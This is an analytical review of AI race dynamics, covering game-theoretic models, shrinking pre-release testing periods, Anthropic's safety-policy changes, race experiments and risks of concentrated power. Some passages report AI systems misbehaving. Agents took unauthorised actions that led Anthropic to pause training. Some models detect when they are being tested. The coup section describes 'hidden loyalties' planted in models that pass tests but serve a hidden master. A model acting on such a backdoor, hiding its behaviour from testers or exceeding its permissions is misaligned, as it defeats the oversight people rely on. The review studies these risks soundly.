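*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first appeared December 2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion. Two players, which could be firms or states, each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Suppose, again only for illustration, that deployment costs 10 and is safe with probability 80%, that each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and that only the player that deploys first can win the prize, *V*. A player that deploys expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 10. If it lets the other deploy instead, it expects −20.

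The expected loss from catastrophe is 20 whichever player deploys, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. Deploying is the better choice whenever *V* is above 12.5, but its expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss from a catastrophe is 200 instead of 100, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 62.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

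The algebra is correct, but the result depends on which choices it compares. Tan compares deploying now with waiting while a rival deploys now, just as unsafely. Waiting can't reduce the danger in that comparison, so the danger cancels out. In the two-firm example, being careful still lowered the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points when the rival was fast, so the firm chose to be careful once *L* was large enough. If being careful had not lowered the chance at all, no value of *L* would have been enough.

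The comparison also leaves out the possibility that both players wait. In other models, a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that those models describe the choice before a race begins, and that once it is under way each player has to assume the other will keep accelerating. That may be true in the last few weeks of a very close race, when there's no time to see what a rival does and respond, but it is less convincing for a race that lasts years.

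Tan is more persuasive on developers who trust themselves more than their rivals. Suppose a firm thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, this difference adds 20 units to the value of going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of one can have the strongest reason to hurry. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders entered the industry for reasons much like this. A firm that really is safer may be justified in hurrying, but when two rivals each believe they are the safer one, at least one is wrong.

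### When can firms hold each other back?

In a long race, firms can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. Danger begins when the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, and it grows with the gap. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does, with no finish line or single prize.

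If the risk from racing, expressed as a rate, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, all-out racing can't last, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. Between these cutoffs, either racing or keeping to a safe pace can sustain itself. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half the maximum speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it advances at nine tenths of the maximum. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth.

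Pacing requires the leader to slow down and let its rival catch up, which few companies would want to do. It also requires firms to notice when a rival cheats. Developers have internal models that outsiders can't see, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis includes a delay between building a capability and deploying it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. At some intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough, but when the risk is high enough, it can survive any delay.

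*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, is about firms that stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop eventually. If they find out only after a delay, both may race forever, because the first to stop falls behind while its rival continues unaware. The problem is worse when each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop, and if trust is low enough, no sensible firm stops.

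Better monitoring doesn't always help firms stop. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by carrying on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that at some levels of trust, somewhat faster detection destroys an agreement to stop together, and only much faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile.

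### How large might the effect be?

Most of these models show only the direction of an effect. Gan (2026) tries to estimate its size in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that beats human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI systems more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later step less dangerous.

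| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must improve safety before a laboratory accepts it. Under the common rule, which maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, they accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the delay in rewards. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates. The other 7.5 come from the chance of taking the prize from a rival.

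Much of this comes from the model's inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the prize so that the model would produce that share. As Gan acknowledges, this guaranteed that the prize would be powerful. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is set at 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the prize explains an average of 44% of that gap, compared with 65% in the main case.

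The 69-month figure deserves even less weight. The laboratories in the model lose only about 3% of their final payoff for each year of delay, and the calculation leaves out what customers would gain from better AI in the meantime. With so little lost by waiting, it isn't surprising that a joint plan would wait for years. The row with a 12-month limit is probably more useful to a policymaker. If the rest of the set-up is right, a year's delay under a common rule cuts the risk from 75% to 47%.

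Two comparisons within the model are more informative than its totals. With two laboratories instead of three, the period lasts about 28 months and the risk is 53%; with four or five, it lasts about 15 months and the risk is 81%. More firms mean more danger both in this model, where each laboratory brings its own computing power, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where the firms divide a fixed amount. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, partly because Gan's main version holds the industry's total danger at any given pace fixed as laboratories join. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

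If one of the three laboratories alone adopts the common rule's pace, the others cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about convincing commitments by one firm, because competitors in their model slow down in response. In Gan's model, the response depends on the prize. If the prize is small compared with what every laboratory keeps anyway, rivals may speed up slightly when one laboratory slows down.

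### If second place is worth something

Tan's suicide region exists only if the winner gets almost the whole prize. In the illustration above, it disappears if the loser gets 40% of the prize, because the two thresholds then meet at 62.5. The two-firm example is just as sensitive to how the prize is split. If the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, still only when there is no catastrophe, the prisoner's dilemma ends at *L* = 25 instead of 137.5, and being careful is always best when *L* is above 250 instead of 700. If the loser gets more than about 37, a firm facing a careful rival prefers to be careful even when *L* is zero.

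Bova and colleagues get a similar result from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model by adding a *windfall clause*, a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If firms value those donations as highly as winning, promising to donate half the prize halves the effective enmity. With two firms and maximum enmity, the risk in the earlier example falls from 67% to 42%. Firms also have more reason to sign up when the race is more dangerous. But a company that has just won control of the world's most powerful technology might not keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem.

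In Gan's model, every surviving laboratory already gets something, and the prize is half of the industry's final value. When he cuts the prize to a quarter, the risk falls from 75% to 49%. He also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so they all choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

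The current AI market is some way from winner-takes-all, since rivals have caught up within months and customers have moved between developers. If that continues, models of AI competition that assume one decisive prize overstate the pressure to race. But they may be about right if a small lead in recursive self-improvement could become a decisive strategic advantage. Developers' beliefs about this matter more than the truth, because a firm that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will race just as hard as if it were right.

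When the reward for being first is smaller, firms can make the opposite mistake and wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release a product now or spend a period testing it privately. The first to release keeps more than half the market, but not necessarily all of it. Depending on the risk and on how good private tests are, the firms may rush, or each may hold back in the hope that the other will release first and find out whether the technology is safe. Holding back can leave the firms jointly worse off, because neither learns from real use. Waiting to learn from a rival's release only makes sense for harms that a firm can stop by withdrawing the product, not for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

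### If being careful costs less speed

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers give up a unit of speed for every unit of safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms fund both from one budget. Gan instead fixes safety research at 5% of computing power and lets laboratories choose only their speed. When he raises the safety share to 25%, racing laboratories increase capability research from half of their computing power to all of the remaining 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be 4%.

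In the two-firm example, safety research can even raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose researchers find a way to halve the danger of going fast, so that a fast winner causes a catastrophe 10% of the time, and *L* is 200. Two careful firms still expect 37.5 each, but a firm that races against a careful rival now expects 54 instead of 30, which turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. The discovery halves the risk from 20% to 10% if the firms were already racing, but doubles it from 5% to 10% if they had been holding back.

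Safety work that lets a careful firm keep up has no such drawback. If a careful firm won half its races against a fast one, being careful would be its best choice in every case, even with *L* at zero, because it would be more likely to survive and collect the prize. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on something like this, where customers and recruits make up for the speed a careful company loses. But they can only reward care they can see, and a customer can judge a finished product far more easily than the tests a company skipped.

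## Do AI companies under competitive pressure cut corners?

Outside testers now often get only days with a new AI model, while some used to get months. Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to pause, citing its competitors. Both changes are consistent with the fear that competition makes developers careless. But AI companies have also copied one another's safety policies and delayed work to their own disadvantage, and nobody has yet separated the effect of competition from other changes in how companies build and test models.

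### Time to test before release

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has outside experts test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. It then describes the tests in a *system card*, a report published with the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods disclosed in system cards and testers' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models listed, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

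| Model | Released | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Up to 7 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
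| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Up to 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The first two rows probably make the fall look steeper than it was. According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022, but we can't tell from that date how long any of them had the model. The GPT-4o figure covers a programme in which many people tried successive versions, while most later rows describe one organisation testing one or two versions.

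Outside testing periods have gone up and down since late 2024. METR had three times as long with GPT-5 as with GPT-4.5. For o3, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks, which may be the same period if OpenAI counted working days. Anthropic's periods have been short throughout. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, the shortest period on the list, although US government testers had a week. Many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length, so the list can't show an industry average.

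Three working days is far less than the minimum of 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which just about met that standard. The testing company Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Five weeks after the model's release on 5 February, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. A late review can still help if the company can end the danger by withdrawing the model.

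By July 2026 some testers were complaining publicly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that they sometimes got days instead of weeks to test a model. Larger tests needed more computing power, and testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on its use. Many models had also become too capable for the existing tests, and some could detect when they were being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testers got short periods and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." A monopolist could treat testers the same way, but competition gives a company a stronger reason to do so when a launch is close.

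### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies rarely explain how long they test, but Anthropic has explained at length why it changed its safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

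Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's commitment always had an exception based on what competitors did. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the commitment's second version, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to regulate. The commitment was therefore weaker than many people believed, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that belief.

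In version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment and separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections, but it now only recommends security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, which the old policy would eventually have required. Anthropic also promised to publish a "roadmap" of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining whether and why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

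Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies dropping the promise by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because of what rivals might do, although the old exception would have let it wait to see what they did.

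Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons as well. It wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but laboratory trials that might settle the matter took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. The company also complained that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has described its highest level of security as "currently not possible". A monopolist would have had the same trouble with tests and security, but it could have paused without losing customers to a rival.

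Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the new policy at first but warmed to it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old rules gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything extra.

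### What Anthropic still promises

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic lists three situations in which it will do more:

- If it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
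- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It means that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress.

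The list leaves out the most worrying case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A sensible player in a trust dilemma behaves roughly the same way, taking care if the others do and otherwise making no commitment. This approach works badly when companies can't see one another's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

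OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. Under its revised Preparedness Framework, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. OpenAI thus keeps its full requirements until a rival is visibly careless, while Anthropic adopts its strictest ones only if rivals are visibly careful or far behind. OpenAI's rule is safer when companies don't know what their rivals are doing, assuming each company follows its own policy.

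Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps the promises about competitors. Some of the revisions made the policy stricter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must disclose when it has removed material from the public version. Another change loosened the policy. Anthropic now has to show the complete report to only 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. It gave the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth as reasons.

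### Evidence withheld from competitors

Competition can also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

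Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would also give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Both reasons are plausible, and both depend on Anthropic having competitors, though an outsider can't tell how much each one influenced the decision.

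Companies don't always withhold this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. None of them withheld information that mattered to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions that METR marked in the report. Details of how AI speeds up research are probably worth more to a rival than most safety findings.

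### Two race experiments

The formal models of AI races assume that players respond rationally to one another. Two studies in 2026 used a simple game to see how players actually behave.

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points but risked a setback that would cost them everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the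 group.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general taste for gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction, though people played somewhat more safely in both groups than in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

The scoring helps explain why a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter people. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win. It carries only a 10% risk of a setback and scores about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying.

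The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about twice as high if the opponent had just done so. When the researchers allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind took more risks only when both players had just chosen safe development, and this result was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

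A larger problem is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Unsafe development also paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen it even with nobody to race against. The study therefore shows how people behave during a race, but not how much of their risk-taking was due to competition.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and recorded 60 plays by each. Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. In races with three to five players, run with two of the OpenAI models, unsafe play did not change steadily as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading (33% against 20%).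 But when the instructions described the company's executive as comfortable with risk, it took more risks when it was leading.

It isn't clear that the models understand the game they are playing. The researchers checked this most closely in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The results also depend so much on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions that the study is weak evidence about how companies behave.

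### Evidence of a race to the top

The spread of safety policies is the best evidence that companies raise one another's standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules requiring such frameworks, so companies that would rather not have one now have to publish one.

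Competition for customers and recruits was only one reason companies adopted such policies. METR was promoting them in September 2023, and governments were asking for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish one. A company can also copy another's policy without its strictest parts, and the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic now include exceptions for when a rival is careless.

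In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when unsure. Rivals have a good reason to look hard for each other's faults, which makes them useful testers. But the models had already been released, so the tests couldn't delay a launch.

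Amodei puts more weight on a tactic in which recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to go elsewhere. He says this works "almost without fail" and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, though he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so others can't check the claim. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. He also objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which isn't worth it if the safety standards at the "top" are still inadequate.

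Companies have also slowed down to their own disadvantage. After its agents took unauthorised actions in mid-2026, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose a pause, after OpenAI. Both companies were responding to incidents that had embarrassed them, and a company might pause after such an incident however many competitors it had.

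In November 2026 Anthropic announced another delay, this time without such a trigger. It said it had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

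Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November as if nothing had changed. The best reason to believe in the delay, which the article also notes, is that Anthropic mentioned it in October in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The delay is therefore probably real, and it hurt Anthropic, though an outsider can't say how much.

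### Separating competition from other causes

Testing periods could have shrunk even without competition between developers. If software can now run in a day the checks that used to take a month, a shorter period doesn't make testing less thorough. That doesn't explain Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6, because people still need time to design new experiments, but it may well explain shorter periods for routine tests that a company repeats on every model. Outsiders could check this only if developers published how many hours testers worked, which tests they ran and which they had no time for.

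Another possible cause is that each new model differs less from the last. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and a modest improvement on a model that testers already know may need less work than a completely new one. But competition is probably one reason companies release models so often, so it may still be partly responsible.

Companies' internal schedules would provide more direct evidence. If developers often cut planned tests short soon after learning that a rival was about to launch, competition would be the likely cause. Cost or habit would be a more likely explanation if tests were just as short when no rival launch was near. An evaluator working inside a company could collect this information without publishing technical secrets.

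Government reviews may provide another test of whether competition makes companies cut corners. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). If companies accept long reviews only when their rivals do, fear of falling behind is deterring them from doing so on their own. A binding rule would be even more informative, because it would remove the advantage of rushing and leave the other causes of corner-cutting in place.

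The laboratory version is easier to run. Researchers could have people play the same game alone, against one rival, or against several, and could vary how much the runner-up receives.

Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. A later delay, when competitors were closer, lasted about six weeks. This fits the race models' prediction that a company will slow down for longer when it is further ahead, but two delays by one company, for different reasons and at different stages of development, can't establish a pattern.

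## What could someone do with sole control of advanced AI, and do rivals prevent it?

Many people accept the risk that competition makes developers careless because they are more afraid of a single party controlling the most capable AI. On 14 September 2026 Altman warned that AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of AI, or if AI concentrated power in one person, company or country. He wrote that avoiding both would mean following a "narrow middle path" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*).

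Altman gave two examples of excessive power, one country and one lab, in posts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026). They need different remedies, since a rival lab can't do much about a country that is too powerful. Concentrated control raises at least four fears: that a few firms will dominate the market, that a firm will overpower its own government, that a leader will use AI to escape domestic checks, and that one state will dominate the others.

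### Firms and states that outgrow their rivals

Market dominance is the mildest of the four and requires no misconduct. If most of the economy runs on two or three companies' models, those companies set the prices, decide who gets the best models, and choose what the models will and won't do. Angelo compares today's AI companies with the railway companies that divided North America into time zones in 1883, a useful change that a few private companies decided on for everyone else. A government can still break up or regulate such companies, as long as it remains stronger than they are.

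A company might become stronger than its government if officials and armed forces came to depend on its models, or if it kept a far more capable model for itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei notes that AI companies already have large data centres and the most expertise. Some also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, and he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" them. But AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what a takeover requires would be illegal or at least very suspicious if they did it. Amodei, who admits that the subject is awkward for him as the head of an AI company, ranks these companies as a smaller threat than the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with leading AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres.

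Domination by one state would require a large military advantage. Amodei imagines one country's military controlling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI models that outthink human experts. He writes that it would outsmart countries without anything similar, as humans would outsmart mice in a war. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a state, because its AI might find enemy submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. The state might also take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, without doing anything that clearly justified a nuclear response. Amodei isn't sure that any of this is feasible, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on deterrence.

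### Rulers who need fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refuse, the ruler falls. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. They describe three ways a small group could then seize power.

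In one scenario, a head of state or company replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A president could commission an army of drones that obeys the commander-in-chief, and justify it as faster and cheaper than human soldiers. If he later told it to arrest the legislature, there would be no human soldiers to refuse the order.

In another, someone builds a *hidden loyalty* into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves that person when it matters. An executive, a few engineers or a foreign spy might do this. If the model helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, so a person who tampered with one early model could eventually control many later ones, including military ones.

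The third way is *exclusive access*. A few people inside a laboratory might have a much more capable model than anyone else, and enough computing power to run many copies of it. They could have it plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons, and no outsider would know the model existed. This becomes more likely if AI speeds up AI research, because companies may then keep their best models internal for longer before releasing them to customers.

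Amodei similarly worries about having too few "fingers on the button", because one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He also writes that it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but he thinks AI could transcribe them all and work out the political loyalties of most citizens.

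These mechanisms require AI that can reliably replace people in many jobs, but not superintelligence. A ruler whose drones need thousands of mechanics and programmers still depends on those people. The danger therefore grows gradually, as fewer people could stop him by refusing to cooperate.

### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. The experts assessed 24 risks over the following five years, and each rated severity only for risks in their own field.

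| | Power centralisation | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with no new measures | 18% | 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with practical measures | 11% | 7% |

The experts rated "competitive dynamics", meaning companies or states releasing unsafe AI because they are racing, about as severe as power centralisation, and put both among the five worst risks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

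The 18% estimate covers more than the risk of dictatorship. The study's definition of power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and its definition of catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths or "authoritarian lock-in", so an expert could have given a high figure while thinking mainly about inequality. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 25%.

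In the last row, which may be more informative, the experts expected practical measures to cut the danger from racing by more than half, but that from concentrated power by only about two fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues warn that higher risks have more room to fall, but that can't explain this difference, since the experts rated power centralisation slightly higher to begin with and expected it to fall less.

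### What rivals can do about it

Rivals can limit a leader's power by matching its capabilities, offering its customers an alternative, and exposing what it does wrong. Which rivals matter depends on what people fear the leader will do.

| Fear | Who could check it | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms dominate the market | Other developers | They may rely on the same chips and clouds |
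| A firm overpowers its government | Other developers, if the government can use their models | The leader may hide its best model |
| A leader escapes domestic checks | Developers that refuse to help | The leader needs only one that agrees |
| One state dominates the rest | Other states with comparable AI | They may oppress their own people |

Being able to switch to a rival's AI helps customers much more than citizens. A business that finds its chatbot pushing the developer's politics can replace it, but someone under surveillance by a police force's AI can't choose a different police force. Exposure by rivals protects both groups better, because competing developers have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in a model and a commercial reason to publicise it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's released models, though neither could have tested a model whose existence the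 other kept secret.

Using several suppliers can also make a hidden loyalty less dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI company has a 5% chance of supplying an army with a model that has an undetected hidden loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all the army's AI systems are compromised. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the systems, that chance falls to 1 in 8,000, and the chance that at least two thirds of the systems are compromised is 0.7%. But the chance that at least some of them are compromised rises to 14%.

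Three suppliers are therefore much safer than one if a coup needs most of the army, but more dangerous if it needs only a third. Davidson and his co-authors point out that small forces have succeeded in coups when the rest of the army did not intervene. The other two suppliers' systems help only if they would resist. The calculation also depends on the suppliers being independent, which they would not be if one group of spies could tamper with all three.

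Competition weakens each company's power to block a request by refusing it, even when refusing is right. Suppose a government wants help with illegal surveillance, and each company would independently refuse with probability 70%. If there is only one company, the government fails 70% of the time. If there are three and it needs help from only one, it fails 34% of the time, because all three would have to refuse.

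### When the check fails

Recursive self-improvement could make rivals much less useful as a check on the leader. Suppose a rival is three months behind when AI systems doing research make the leader's progress ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the point where the leader sped up, the leader has done work that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, so the same three-month lag now means a much larger gap between their models. With a twofold speed-up, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic compared with a year earlier, the leader would have done only six months' worth. Amodei worries about such a "runaway advantage". Diminishing returns could shrink it, as Arbel and Tokson expect, but a temporary advantage might still last long enough for a coup.

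A small number of rivals is also easier to control. A president who wants every leading developer's cooperation has to pressure only three or four chief executives, who can also coordinate with one another more easily than thirty could. If the companies all operate in one country, their rivalry can restrain each of them, but it doesn't restrain a government that has authority over them all.

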